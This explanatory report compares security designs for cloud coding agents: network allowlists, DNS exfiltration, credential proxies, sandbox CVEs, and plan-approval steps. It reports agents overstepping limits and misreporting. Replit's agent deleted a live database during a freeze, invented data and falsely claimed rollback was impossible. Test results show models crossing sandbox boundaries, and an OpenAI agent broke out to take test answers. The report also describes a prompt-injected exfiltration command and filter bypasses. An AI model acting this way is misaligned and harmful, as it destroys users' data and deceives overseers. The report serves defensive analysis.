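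All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, an intermediate server that OpenAI runs for security and to prevent abuse. Some programs don't use a proxy unless someone configures them to. In the Alpaca thread, the user got a network-unreachable error, and another user replied that requests from Node, which runs JavaScript, had to be pointed to the proxy. A developer who thinks the error comes from a domain missing from the allowlist may widen the list without fixing anything.

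OpenAI lists four risks of internet access:

- Prompt injection from untrusted pages.
- Theft of code or secrets.
- Malware or vulnerable packages that the agent brings into the project.
- Material whose licence restricts how the project may use it.

It illustrates the first two with a bug report that includes a command for the agent to run. The command looks like a way to reproduce the bug, but it sends details of the latest code change to an outside server. Either limit would have stopped that request, since the server is not on the preset list and the command uses POST. OpenAI advises customers to allow only the domains and methods they need and to review the agent's output and work log. Customers can find a leak in the log only after it has happened, so reviewing the log can't replace the limits.

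In *Codex agent internet access*, Willison called the approach sensible on the day OpenAI released it. He liked that access was off by default and that customers who turned it on could use an allowlist, but he had a reservation about the length of the preset list.

### Allowed sites can carry data out

The "Common dependencies" allowlist had 71 domains when Willison wrote about it and still had 71 in September 2026. He warned that any of them might offer a way to get data out. The list includes GitHub and GitLab, where anyone can open an account and store files. An allowlist filters by site, so it can't block data based on which account will receive it.

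PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* says that security researchers have demonstrated such leaks through sites on the preset list and that the attacks still work. PromptArmor sells security services and so has an interest in the problem, but its claim fits how these sites work.

Blocking POST and similar methods, advice Willison thought wise, makes this harder but not impossible. Even a request that only fetches a page sends the server an address, which can contain data. Many servers also log the addresses requested.

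A short list is therefore much safer than the preset. The shop in the example might allow only its payment provider's documentation site. An agent following a planted instruction could then send data only to that provider, and an attacker would need some way to collect it from there. But each site the shop adds for convenience gives an attacker another place to try.

### Faults in the filter

An allowlist also needs a filter that correctly interprets every connection. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) lists several ways this has gone wrong. For instance, a policy checker and a proxy may parse the same site name differently, or an attacker may turn a trusted package service into a relay. Tuttle wrote the article for Vercel, which sells a sandbox with such a filter.

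GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, a tool for confining programs. The tool did not properly enforce the network restriction when the policy allowed no domains, which is the strictest possible allowlist. Anthropic has since released a fix.

Before allowing a connection, the filter OpenAI provides for Codex on a user's own computer checks whether the site's name leads to a public address or to a private one inside the user's network. An attacker who controls the name may be able to change where it leads after the check. OpenAI says the check reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, and advises users who face such attackers to add controls at a lower level of the network.

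Turning the network off avoids most of these problems, because the filter no longer has to distinguish good destinations from bad ones. But the block has to cover name lookups too. Before a program can connect to a site by name, it looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system. That lookup may reach a server run by whoever owns the name, so it can carry data out even if the program never connects to the site.

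*AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the security company BeyondTrust found this gap in an Amazon service for running agents' code. Amazon had described one mode as having no network access, but that mode still allowed name lookups, which BeyondTrust used to send data out and receive commands. Amazon said the behaviour was intended. Customers who needed complete isolation could have closed the route by following Amazon's advice to use another mode, in which they control the network themselves, and to filter name lookups.

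BeyondTrust tested Amazon's service, so its result doesn't show whether Codex has the same weakness. OpenAI says its "off" setting blocks internet access completely.

### The Vercel flaw of October 2026

Vercel Sandbox, which lets developers run code from agents and other untrusted sources, leaves the network open by default. Customers can switch to an allowlist or block all outgoing traffic, including DNS lookups, and can change the setting while the sandbox is running. Vercel suggests the same sequence that Codex uses, which is to install packages with the network open and then close it before running untrusted code.

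The filter runs on the host, outside the microVM, where code in the sandbox can't switch it off. Tuttle explains that the filter reads the name of the requested site from the unencrypted start of each connection and compares it with the allowlist. It also checks the IP address. If both are acceptable, it normally passes the rest of the connection through without decrypting it.

On 12 October 2026, the security startup AIR published a way around this filter. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported that the method exploits the way servers check digital certificates, the files computers use to prove their identity. In AIR's demonstration, code in the sandbox contacted only an approved server, but caused that server to send data to a second one the attacker controlled. The filter detected only the permitted connection.

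AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel had told his team that it did not yet know how it would fix the problem and needed time to find a patch. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw in an attack but could not rule it out. The method does not depend on the agent's motives, although Hoffman, whose company sells AI security, spoke of agents "going rogue". A malicious package running in the sandbox could also use it.

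In August, Vercel had opened a two-week contest offering $1 million to people who could break its sandbox, and ITPro reported that defeating the firewall was one of the goals. Hoffman said the flaw appeared to have existed for a long time, so it was probably there during the contest.

The allowlist failed because it governed the sandbox's own connections but not what an approved server did next. Vercel's strictest mode would have prevented this, because it doesn't let the sandbox contact any server. A customer whose work requires a connection can't use that mode throughout, but can still limit the loss by allowing fewer sites, closing the network as soon as the agent no longer needs it, and keeping secrets out of the sandbox.

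## Claude Code on the web: credentials stay outside the sandbox

Claude Code on the web, which Anthropic launched in October 2025, lets its agent use a GitHub account throughout its work while keeping the account's token outside the sandbox. When the agent downloads private code or sends changes back, a credential proxy outside the sandbox adds the token to the requests it approves. Codex instead deletes a project's secrets before its agent starts, so the agent can't use the accounts they give access to.

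### One push, from the agent to GitHub

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a calendar app that shows the wrong day to users in Japan. The developer has already connected a GitHub account, and Anthropic stores its token, encrypted, on Anthropic's own servers. A new machine starts in the cloud, and git, the program that tracks versions of the code, copies the project onto it. The agent finds the error, corrects it and runs the tests. It then has to push (send) the result to a branch, a separate line of development, on GitHub.

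Git would normally present the developer's token to GitHub along with the push. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic describes a longer route:

1. Git sends the push to Anthropic's proxy, together with a scoped credential, one that is good only for a limited purpose. Anthropic creates this credential for the proxy. It is not the developer's GitHub token.
2. The proxy verifies the credential and looks at the request itself. It checks the repository and the branch, and refuses a push to any branch except the one set for the session.
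3. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the developer's real token.
4. The proxy sends the request to GitHub, which handles it as it would any push from the developer's account.

In *Deep Dive into Claude Code on the Web Specifications*, the software engineer Oikon (2025) found the branch rule in the harness's instructions to the model. The branch name had to begin with "claude/" and end with the session's identifier, or the push would fail. The proxy's check still applies if the model ignores those instructions.

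Customers can store keys for other services in the same way. Anthropic calls these keys network secrets and attaches them to matching requests after the requests leave the session. According to the blogger oldeucryptoboi in *The Upstream Proxy*, a small relay inside the sandbox passes each program's traffic to a gateway outside, which decrypts the request so it can add the credential. Programs in the sandbox that don't accept the gateway's certificate will fail with a certificate error.

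### A borrowed key and a copied key

Deleting a secret gives more protection than a proxy does, but it also rules out any work that needs the account.

| | Secret left in the sandbox | Secret deleted before the agent starts | Secret held by a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent use the account? | Yes | No | Yes, within the proxy's limits |
| Can hostile code copy the key? | Yes | No, if no copy remains on the disk | No, if the proxy sends it only to the right place |
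| What can an attacker do with the key after the session? | Use it until somebody cancels it | Nothing | Nothing |

The last row matters because stolen keys are often used too soon for anyone to cancel them, or so much later that nobody is watching. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 software packages with decoy keys hidden in them. In the first round of 100, the median time before someone tried an Amazon cloud key was 51 seconds. Bots also tested the OpenAI keys soon after publication, but then mostly left them alone. About a month after the last upload, someone used one of those keys to empty its account within a day.

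These keys were in public registries that bots scan constantly, so a key stolen from a private sandbox might not be used as fast. The delay is the more relevant finding here, because an attacker who has copied a key can use it long after the agent's session ends, while one who can only use it through a proxy has to act during the session.

Docker makes a similar point about its own sandboxes, where code inside can call a program outside to log in on its behalf. In a summary of Docker's article, @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる* (2026) notes that the code can't extract the key but can use it while the sandbox runs. Docker relies on its network rules to limit where the code can use the key.

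A proxy protects only the secrets that somebody gives it. If a password is already in the project's files, it enters the sandbox with the code. Claude Code can upload a project directly from a developer's computer, and on macOS and Linux it leaves out uncommitted git changes to files whose names suggest keys or passwords. It still uploads the committed versions of those files, and a full copy includes the history of every branch. The agent may therefore be able to find a password that someone committed years ago and later deleted. The remedy is to revoke such passwords, because deleting them from the current version leaves them in the history.

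Companies can also run sessions on their own machines, much as Devin's customers can with Outposts. Those that do must supply the GitHub credentials themselves and can't use the network secrets feature, so the protection described here covers only machines that Anthropic hosts.

### Why Anthropic wants both file and network isolation

Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections, because each restriction fails without the other. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access can read a sensitive file, such as an SSH key, and send it to an attacker. If only the network is restricted, the agent can use its file access to escape the sandbox and reach the network that way. Anthropic doesn't explain how the agent would escape, but it could, for instance, alter one of the automatically run files that NVIDIA warns about.

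The argument best fits a developer's laptop, where the agent works next to personal files and programs. For that case, Claude Code has a local sandbox that lets commands change files only in the project's folder and sends their traffic through a proxy that checks each domain. On a cloud machine, which holds no personal files, the network limits matter more.

Anthropic limits network access by default in its hosted sessions and lets customers turn network access off. Even then, Claude Code must still exchange data with Anthropic's servers, where the model runs, and Anthropic warns that data may leave the machine through this connection.

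A sandbox can also fail to start. GitLab uses the open-source version of Anthropic's local sandbox for its own agents. If a job lacks the necessary system privileges, for example, the sandbox can't start, and by default the agent runs without it and a warning appears in the log. Both barriers are then missing, though the job may otherwise seem to have gone well. GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes such a job fail instead, but GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own container image.

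### The 84% figure

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The company gave this figure when it launched the local sandbox and the web version together. It probably describes mainly the local sandbox, because that is where Claude Code had been asking for approval before most commands.

Anthropic didn't publish the number of users, the kinds of task or how it counted prompts. More importantly, the figure measures interruptions, not safety. A sandbox that allowed every website would also reduce prompts, perhaps by more. Judging safety would require knowing how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped, and whether any of the eliminated prompts were for actions a person should have refused.

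The reduction could still make people safer indirectly. Anthropic wants fewer prompts because of approval fatigue, and it is plausible that someone who sees 16 requests reads them more carefully than someone who sees 100. But the 84% figure doesn't measure how carefully people read the requests.

### What separates one session from another

Anthropic says that each hosted session runs in an isolated virtual machine, and says on its help pages that the machine exists only for that one task. Two outside observers have instead described a container. Oikon looked at the environment from the inside in November 2025 and found the container running under gVisor's substitute kernel. Oldeucryptoboi says it sits behind a load balancer from Google's managed service for running containers.

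These accounts may all be correct. Anthropic could run gVisor inside a virtual machine, be using the term loosely, or have changed the system since Oikon's test. Oikon warned that the sandbox's behaviour had already changed once. A customer who needs to know whether an attacker would face a hardware boundary would need to ask Anthropic. The answer is public for the local sandbox, which uses bubblewrap on Linux and seatbelt on macOS. Both restrict programs that share the computer's own kernel.

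Claude Code itself runs inside the sandbox, according to Oikon's account, whereas Devin's loop runs outside the Devbox. Hostile code in the sandbox shares a machine with the harness and might interfere with it. A limit can survive such an attack only if something outside the machine enforces it, as Anthropic's git proxy does.

If a Claude Code session is inactive for long enough, Anthropic reclaims the machine. When the user returns, Anthropic starts a new machine and restores the conversation, but not the commands that were running on the old one. This is less convenient than Devin, which saves memory and resumes every program, but it means that an intruder's program stops when Anthropic reclaims the machine.

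### What the proxy lets a hijacked agent do

A credential proxy can check where a request is going, but not whether the developer would have wanted it. An agent that follows a planted instruction can still push harmful code to its own branch, and the proxy will attach the real token because the repository and branch are correct. If the repository is public, the agent could also push private material it found elsewhere, and anyone could read it as soon as the push succeeded, before a reviewer had seen it.

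In September 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* warned that a session can reach any repository the connected GitHub account can see, even if Claude's GitHub app is installed on only a few of them. Anthropic advised companies to restrict the account's access on GitHub itself. Otherwise, an employee who can read hundreds of private repositories gives the agent access to all of them, even for a small fix in one.

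The French AI company Mistral sets a tighter limit for its own coding agent. According to Mistral AI's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, the agent's repository token has either the user's permissions or those the user's company granted to Mistral's app, whichever are narrower. The company can therefore give the agent less access than the employee has.

Some settings don't restrict the GitHub connection even though they appear to. CodeRabbit, which makes a code-review tool that works with Claude Code, tells its users that GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy even if they add GitHub to the environment's allowlist. *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web for a bit*, from the Japanese company Classmethod, explains that blocking the git push command in Claude Code's permission rules may not stop every push, because the web version also gives the agent built-in GitHub tools.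 Limits set on GitHub are more dependable, because GitHub receives the request whichever way the agent sends it.

With network secrets, a hijacked agent can do whatever the key allows without seeing the key. If a company stores a key that can read and delete records, for example, the agent can delete records. A read-only key would prevent that. Narrow permissions also help when a key leaks. In the Stony Brook experiment, no one ran up charges on the AI keys with restricted permissions.

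### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

On 30 November 2026 Docker fixed a flaw that let a credential proxy send a key to the wrong place. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs, usually on a developer's own computer. As with Anthropic's system, the real keys stay outside the sandbox. The agent sends its requests with a placeholder, and a proxy on the host replaces it with the key. Docker had advertised this design in July as a way to remove credentials from the agent's reach entirely.

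Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that a third-party kit could still obtain the keys. A kit is a packaged agent configuration that specifies which addresses should receive a key. The developer approves those addresses once. Kennedy writes in *CVE-2026-136998* that a later update to an approved kit could send the developer's real key to an attacker.

The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026) reports that the flaw arose because Docker recorded the approved addresses but never checked requests against them. The proxy checked only that the developer had approved some use of that service's key. It then sent the key to whatever address the current version of the kit specified, even if the developer had not approved that address.

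The attack worked without breaking out of the virtual machine. The developer was unlikely to notice it afterwards, because the log listed the connection as allowed without recording that the proxy had added a key. The missing control was enforcement of the approved destinations, and SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) says the new version applies it to every key. In the meantime, narrow permissions on the key would have reduced the damage, as would a separate key for each sandbox, since Docker by default shares a stored key among all the sandboxes on a computer.

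Kennedy tested the flaw with a dummy Anthropic key and a server on his own machine, and nobody has reported a real attack. Thirteen built-in integrations used the same code, including those for OpenAI, GitHub and Google. The flaw had existed since September, when Docker introduced the approval system that was supposed to control these keys. Some of Docker's other checks worked in Kennedy's tests. For example, a kit could not pass itself off as a built-in agent. His research covered the local product, and it is not known whether Docker's cloud sandboxes ever had the same flaw.

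Kennedy rates it 6.9 out of 10 on the current version of the standard severity scale, and Docker rates it 5.6, because they disagree about whether to count harm to the account that the stolen key opens. Leaving that harm out seems odd for a credential proxy, since its purpose is to protect those accounts.

The same product had an earlier flaw of the opposite kind, in the boundary around the machine. In September, The Hacker News reported that hostile code inside a Docker sandbox on macOS could get out of the shared project folder and read or change other files on the computer. A credential proxy can't make up for that flaw, and a stronger virtual machine would not have helped with the one in November.

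None of this shows that Anthropic's proxy has a similar bug. Its git proxy also has a simpler task, because it only needs to send the real token to the customer's GitHub server. Network secrets are closer to Docker's case, because customers can store keys for many services and the gateway has to match each key to the right requests.

### From a branch to the finished program

A successful push puts the agent's code on a branch, where it doesn't yet affect the program that people use. Normally, Anthropic then notifies the user, who reviews the changes on the website and creates a pull request. Someone with the necessary GitHub permission later merges it into the main version.

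The review page compares the raw contents of the files, so a setting inside the project can't alter how the changes appear to the reviewer. However, its list of changes can be incomplete. Before the first push, it lists the edits Claude made directly but omits changes made by commands Claude ran, such as a code formatter. After a push, it shows everything Claude has pushed but nothing newer. Reviewers should therefore wait for the push, because only pushed changes can enter the project through a pull request.

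Anthropic's branch limit stops the agent from pushing to the main branch, but the project's owners decide who may merge. GitHub lets them protect the main branch and require approval from a second person. Without that rule, the developer who gave the agent the task may be able to merge the result alone, perhaps without reading it.

Projects that use other cloud agents depend on the same rules. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* tells customers to give its GitHub app read and write permission in every repository they want the agent to edit. Cursor's agent also runs all its commands without asking and has internet access by default, so people exercise much of their control at the pull request. Cursor notes that its pull requests meet the requirements of projects that accept only digitally signed changes. A signature helps show where a change came from, but a project that wants a person to read the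 change has to require that separately.

Claude Code can also use a feature called auto-fix to respond to failed tests and reviewers' comments once the pull request is open. It pushes a fix if it is confident in it, and asks the user first if a comment is ambiguous or calls for a major design change. This saves time, but it exposes the agent to text from anyone who can comment, as happens when Devin resumes work to read a review.

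Auto-fix can also cause effects that no one has approved. Claude may use the user's GitHub account to reply to comments, with each reply labeled as coming from Claude Code. In some projects, posting a comment triggers automation that can change the company's live servers, so a reply from Claude could change them before anyone merges the code. Anthropic advises users to check their automation before turning auto-fix on, and to consider leaving it off where a comment can trigger privileged operations.

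Reviewers also need to check scripts and settings files as closely as the main code, because programs outside the sandbox may trust files the agent wrote inside it.

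## Replit, July 2025: a production database deleted without any attacker

In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to change nothing. The agent overreached, and perhaps also made a mistake. Nobody had planted an instruction or stolen a key, and the agent did not break out of its environment. Most of the defences in the products described so far would not have prevented the deletion.

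Replit runs a website where people build programs by describing them to an agent (vibe coding). It also hosts the finished programs and their data. The customer, Jason Lemkin, is an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who start software businesses. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post that quotes the magazine Fast Company, describes his nine days of work with the agent on a front end (the part users see) for a database of business contacts. Replit hosted both. According to The Stack, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

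### What Lemkin ordered and what the agent did

Lemkin posted about the project on X as he went, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) recounts his posts in order. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, although it had cost him $607.70 in three and a half days on top of his $25 monthly plan. He soon complained that the agent covered up bugs with invented data and false reports, and had misreported the result of a test.

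He then declared a "code and action freeze". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the standing instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the whole database during the freeze. By the agent's count, the loss included records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked". According to Gizmodo, it said it had found what looked like an empty database and then run a command that nobody had authorised. Lemkin also asked it to rate the damage out of 100, and it answered 95.

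These confessions, which news reports quoted widely, are weak evidence of what went wrong. A language model will produce a plausible reason for almost anything when asked for one, and "panicked" is a word people often use in apologies. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't check how he worded the freeze or what input the agent had received just before it ran the command.

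Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, so the evidence for it doesn't rest on the agent's account alone. In a post that NDTV reproduced, he said that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which the live app uses. He called this unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. The Stack described "production" as a grand word for a pet project that Lemkin had put together in days. That is a fair point about the scale of the harm, but the agent would have had the same access in an app with thousands of paying customers.

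### The rollback that worked

The agent told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. It said that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, did not cover databases and that all versions of this database were gone. Both statements were false, and on 19 July Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked.

Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while Fast Company credits Replit. Both accounts can be true if he used Replit's rollback feature. The Stack found that Replit's introductory guide already described rollback as covering database changes, so the agent was wrong about what the feature could do.

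The false answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because Lemkin might have believed it and abandoned records that he could still restore. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer. After an accident like this, a user needs to check the database and the list of backups directly, because an agent that has just misjudged the state of the system may misjudge it again.

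Lemkin kept using Replit and tried to impose another freeze on 20 July. By his account, the agent broke it within seconds. He concluded that tools of this kind offered no way to enforce a freeze.

### Why the freeze had no force

The freeze was an instruction in the model's input, and other input could outweigh it, including a query result that seemed to show an empty database, which looks like a fault to repair. A model usually follows such an instruction, but nothing outside the model enforces it. Emphasis may make the model more likely to comply, but it doesn't add enforcement. In a video about the agent's other errors, which included creating a database of 4,000 fictional people, Lemkin said he had told it eleven times in capital letters "not to do this".

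A technical limit takes effect after the model has produced its command. If the agent had connected to the database through a read-only account, the server would have refused the deletion and returned an error, whatever the model had concluded about the freeze, and Lemkin's contacts would have remained intact.

No such limit kept the agent from changing the live records. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that Replit at first used one database for both development and production because this made changes simpler. To build the app, the agent had to write to the same database that held the records it was supposed to leave alone.

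Stronger isolation would not have helped, because isolation restricts what an agent can reach, and this agent's work required access to the live database. A microVM protects the host and other customers, but the database belonged to Lemkin's own project. An allowlist would have had to include the database for the app to work. A credential proxy would have attached the password, because the request was going to the right server.

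Read-only access would have suited the freeze, but Replit could not have made it permanent, because an agent that builds an app has to create tables, change columns and insert test records, sometimes dozens of times in an afternoon. The practical solution is to give the agent a separate database for this work.

### Separate databases, restoration and a planning mode

Masad wrote that his team had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the feature was in beta. Replit offered it for new apps first and planned to extend it to all users, so owners of existing apps did not necessarily have the protection right away.

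Under the new arrangement, the agent works on the development database, and the published app keeps its customers' data in a separate one. If the agent wipes the development database, the user loses test records. Software teams separated the two long before coding agents existed, because people also sometimes run the wrong command.

Masad announced several other changes at the same time. They would have affected Lemkin's case differently:

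| Change | What it does | Effect in Lemkin's case |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | Keeps the agent's work away from live records | Would have prevented the loss |
| Improved rollback | Restores a project to an earlier state | Would only have repaired the loss, as the existing version did |
| Planning-only mode | Lets the user discuss changes while the agent makes none | Would have prevented the loss if the harness blocked commands and the mode was on |
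| Staging environment | Provides a test copy of the app to try before release | Would have prevented the loss only if the agent had worked there without access to live data |

Masad said separation would prevent such deletions "categorically", which slightly overstates the protection. According to Replit's documentation, publishing an app applies any changes in the structure of the development database to the production database, including deleted tables and columns. If the agent deletes a "companies" table in development because it considers the table redundant, the live data is unaffected until the user next publishes the app. The live table is then due for deletion too, along with every record in it. If the agent had only emptied the table, publishing would not affect the live records, because it carries over the structure and not the contents.

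Publishing has therefore become the step where a person can still stop a destructive change. Thom writes that Replit designed the process to need as little from the user as possible. That suits Replit's customers, many of whom have never managed a database, but they are also the least likely to notice a missing table. A publishing step protects them best if it lists each table and column it will delete and waits for the user's explicit approval.

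Even with separate development and production databases, the published app can write to the live data, because it has to save what its users enter. If the agent writes a faulty clean-up routine and the user publishes it, the routine can delete real records without the agent running any command. Tests against the development database might catch this. According to the documentation, users must turn on a switch before they can change live data by hand, which makes an accidental edit less likely.

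### What restoration can't repair

Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* describes automatic checkpoints that save the entire state of a project. Checkpoints help whatever caused the damage, but restoring one discards every change made after it. If a shop's last checkpoint was at nine in the morning and an agent deletes the orders table at noon, a rollback restores the table without the orders placed since nine. Lemkin's list of contacts probably changed slowly enough for this not to matter much. A busy shop would need backups every few minutes, or a continuous log of changes from which it could rebuild the missing orders.

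Restoration also works only if the agent can't delete the backups. Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, which was false but could have been true in a badly designed system. Backups need to be protected by permissions that the agent doesn't have.

Lemkin had wanted a period in which he could talk to the agent while nothing changed, and the planning mode was the closest match. Masad said on 20 July that Replit was still working on it. Its value depends on whether the harness enforces the restriction. If the harness blocks commands that change anything, the mode is an enforced freeze. If the product only adds a sentence telling the model to plan and not act, the user has the same protection that Lemkin had already tried. Even an enforced mode ends when the user tells the agent to start building, and from then on the safety of the live data depends on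 the agent's permissions.

### How often newer models cross a boundary

The models behind Replit's agent in 2025 are now several generations old. Anthropic has since tested how often its models use credentials or files from outside a sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks had no solution inside the sandbox.

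| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is more than twelvefold, far too large to be chance. The gap of 0.2 percentage points between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 means little, since it amounts to about four of the 1,800 scenarios. The Mythos 5.2 result is also relevant to Fable 5.2, the model most customers can use, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards on cybersecurity and biology.

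These figures estimate how often an agent crosses a boundary when it is stuck and has a way across, not how often it does so in everyday work. Anthropic built the scenarios so that a model would usually have to choose between failing the task and crossing the boundary, and it left a way across. Most coding tasks present no such choice, and a well-built sandbox has fewer gaps. At 3.1%, a company whose agents faced 1,000 situations like those in the test would expect about 31 crossings.

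Anthropic's test would not have counted the deletion of Lemkin's database, because Replit's agent used no files or credentials from outside its environment. The agent violated an instruction by misusing access it legitimately had, and a model could do well on the test and still behave this way. Measuring this behavior would require scenarios in which the agent is technically able to take the harmful action and only the user's instructions forbid it.

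The models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In separate behavioural tests, Anthropic looked for signs of this awareness using tools that read a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice. The post criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

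Suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. By the same measure, the share was nearly equal for Mythos 5.1 (35%) and Opus 5.5 (36%), yet Mythos 5.1 crossed the sandbox boundary about six times as often. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tests used different scenarios.

Overreach of the kind Anthropic tested for has also harmed a real company. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that in July 2026 an agent OpenAI was evaluating left an environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to its test.

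## Google Jules: a plan shown for approval before code is written

Jules, Google's cloud coding agent, shows the user a plan before it writes code, and the user can approve the plan or ask for revisions. This lets users discuss changes before the agent makes any, as Jason Lemkin wanted to do with Replit's agent. Google released Jules as an experiment in December 2024 and opened it to everyone in May 2025.

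At the end of October 2026, Google announced that it would gradually shut Jules down and use what it had learned in Antigravity, its newer platform for coding agents, according to 凤凰网科技's *推出不到两年，谷歌关闭AI编程智能体Jules* (2026). TechRadar's *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent* reports that users have until 11 November 2027 to finish their work, after which existing projects become read-only. Devin and several other agents have a similar approval step, so the strengths and faults of that step matter beyond Jules.

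A plan lets the user catch a misunderstanding with little effort. Stopping a harmful action is much harder, and Rehberger's tests in May 2025 showed that Jules's plans did not reliably prevent harmful actions.

### From a request to a pull request

Suppose a town library's website fines a reader for two days because a book due on Saturday came back on Monday. The library was closed on Sunday, so the fine should have covered one day. A developer asks Jules to fix this. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* and Google's *Running Tasks with Jules* describe most of what happens next:

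1. Jules starts a new virtual machine in Google's cloud, copies the project onto it and installs the libraries the project needs.
2. A planning agent reads the code and drafts a plan. If the request is unclear, it asks questions.
3. Jules shows the plan, with a short description, a list of steps and any assumptions. The developer can open each step, comment in the chat and wait for a revised version, then click to approve.
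4. Worker agents carry out the steps. The developer sees each step as it finishes, with an explanation and a small diff for every file.
5. Jules summarises the changes. The developer puts them on a new branch and opens a pull request, where Jules appears as the author of the code.

Rehberger discovered that Jules has separate planning and worker agents when he had it write its standing instructions to a file, though he was not completely sure he had recovered them correctly. By his account, the main agent proposes the plan and assigns subtasks to the workers, which have additional tools, including the command line.

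Users can choose how much to take part in planning. Martin Heller lists three options in his InfoWorld review of Jules: "Interactive plan", "Review plan" and "Plan and go". With "Interactive plan", which Google added in August 2025, Jules asks questions and works out the plan with the user, according to Google's *Changelog* (2025). With "Plan and go", Jules moves from plan to code without pausing.

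### One wrong assumption

For the library's bug, Jules might show a plan like this invented one:

> Stop charging fines for days when the library is closed.
>
> 1. Find the function in the fines module that counts the days between the due date and the return date.
> 2. Change it to leave out Sundays.
> 3. Add a test in which a book due on Saturday and returned on Monday costs one day's fine.
> 4. Run all the tests.
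>
> This plan assumes the library is closed only on Sundays.

Library staff know that the library also closes on public holidays, and the website may already have a calendar of closing days for its opening-hours page. The developer can correct the plan with one sentence asking Jules to use that calendar instead of only leaving out Sundays, and there is no finished code to throw away.

If the developer misses the error, the tests probably won't reveal it, because Jules would base the new test on the same wrong assumption. A reviewer of the pull request would see a small, tidy change that fixes the reported case, and the library would not find the mistake until after the next public holiday.

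This error is easy to catch because the assumption is written in the plan. A plan that read only "correct the day count" would have hidden it. The reviewer also has to know something the agent doesn't, so a contractor who has never seen the library's opening hours might read the whole plan and still approve it. Later sections cover how well developers review plans in practice and whether agents follow approved plans.

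### How Devin presents its plan

Devin makes it easier to check a plan against the code. According to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, Devin starts with a quick assessment that lists the relevant files, its first findings and any questions about the work. It usually follows this with a more detailed plan, which often includes code snippets and links that open the cited code in Devin's own editor.

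The links also help a reviewer notice what Devin has not looked at. If the plan for the library's bug cites the fines module but not the calendar, Devin may not have found the calendar. The first assessment is particularly likely to miss recent work because it relies on an index of the project's main branch. The index might not include a calendar that a colleague added that morning or on another branch, though Devin can search further later in the planning.

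Devin also rates its own confidence as green, yellow or red, a feature introduced in Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025). It gives a rating at the start of a session, after making a plan, and whenever it answers a question about the code. If the rating is below green, Devin asks questions whose answers might raise it. Teams can have Devin rate a list of reported issues without starting any sessions, then assign it only the ones it is most likely to finish.

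Cognition found that green sessions were twice as likely as red ones to end in a merged pull request, but it did not publish the rates. They could be 20% for green and 10% for red, or 80% and 40%, and a team deciding whether to leave green tasks unattended would need to know which.

The rating predicts whether a plan will succeed, not whether it is safe. An agent can be very confident that it knows how to delete a database table. Yet Cognition tied approval to the ratings in May 2025, writing that Devin would wait for approval if it was unsure of its plan and otherwise proceed. If Devin was confident in a wrong plan, it would therefore go ahead without waiting for approval. This could easily happen with the library's bug, because it looks so simple.

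In July 2026, Cognition's guide described a timer instead. By default, Devin waited thirty seconds for feedback and then went ahead. The user could change this in the settings or click "Wait for my approval". Cognition had said in 2025 that it would retire its setting for whether Devin proceeds automatically, but the guide still included one.

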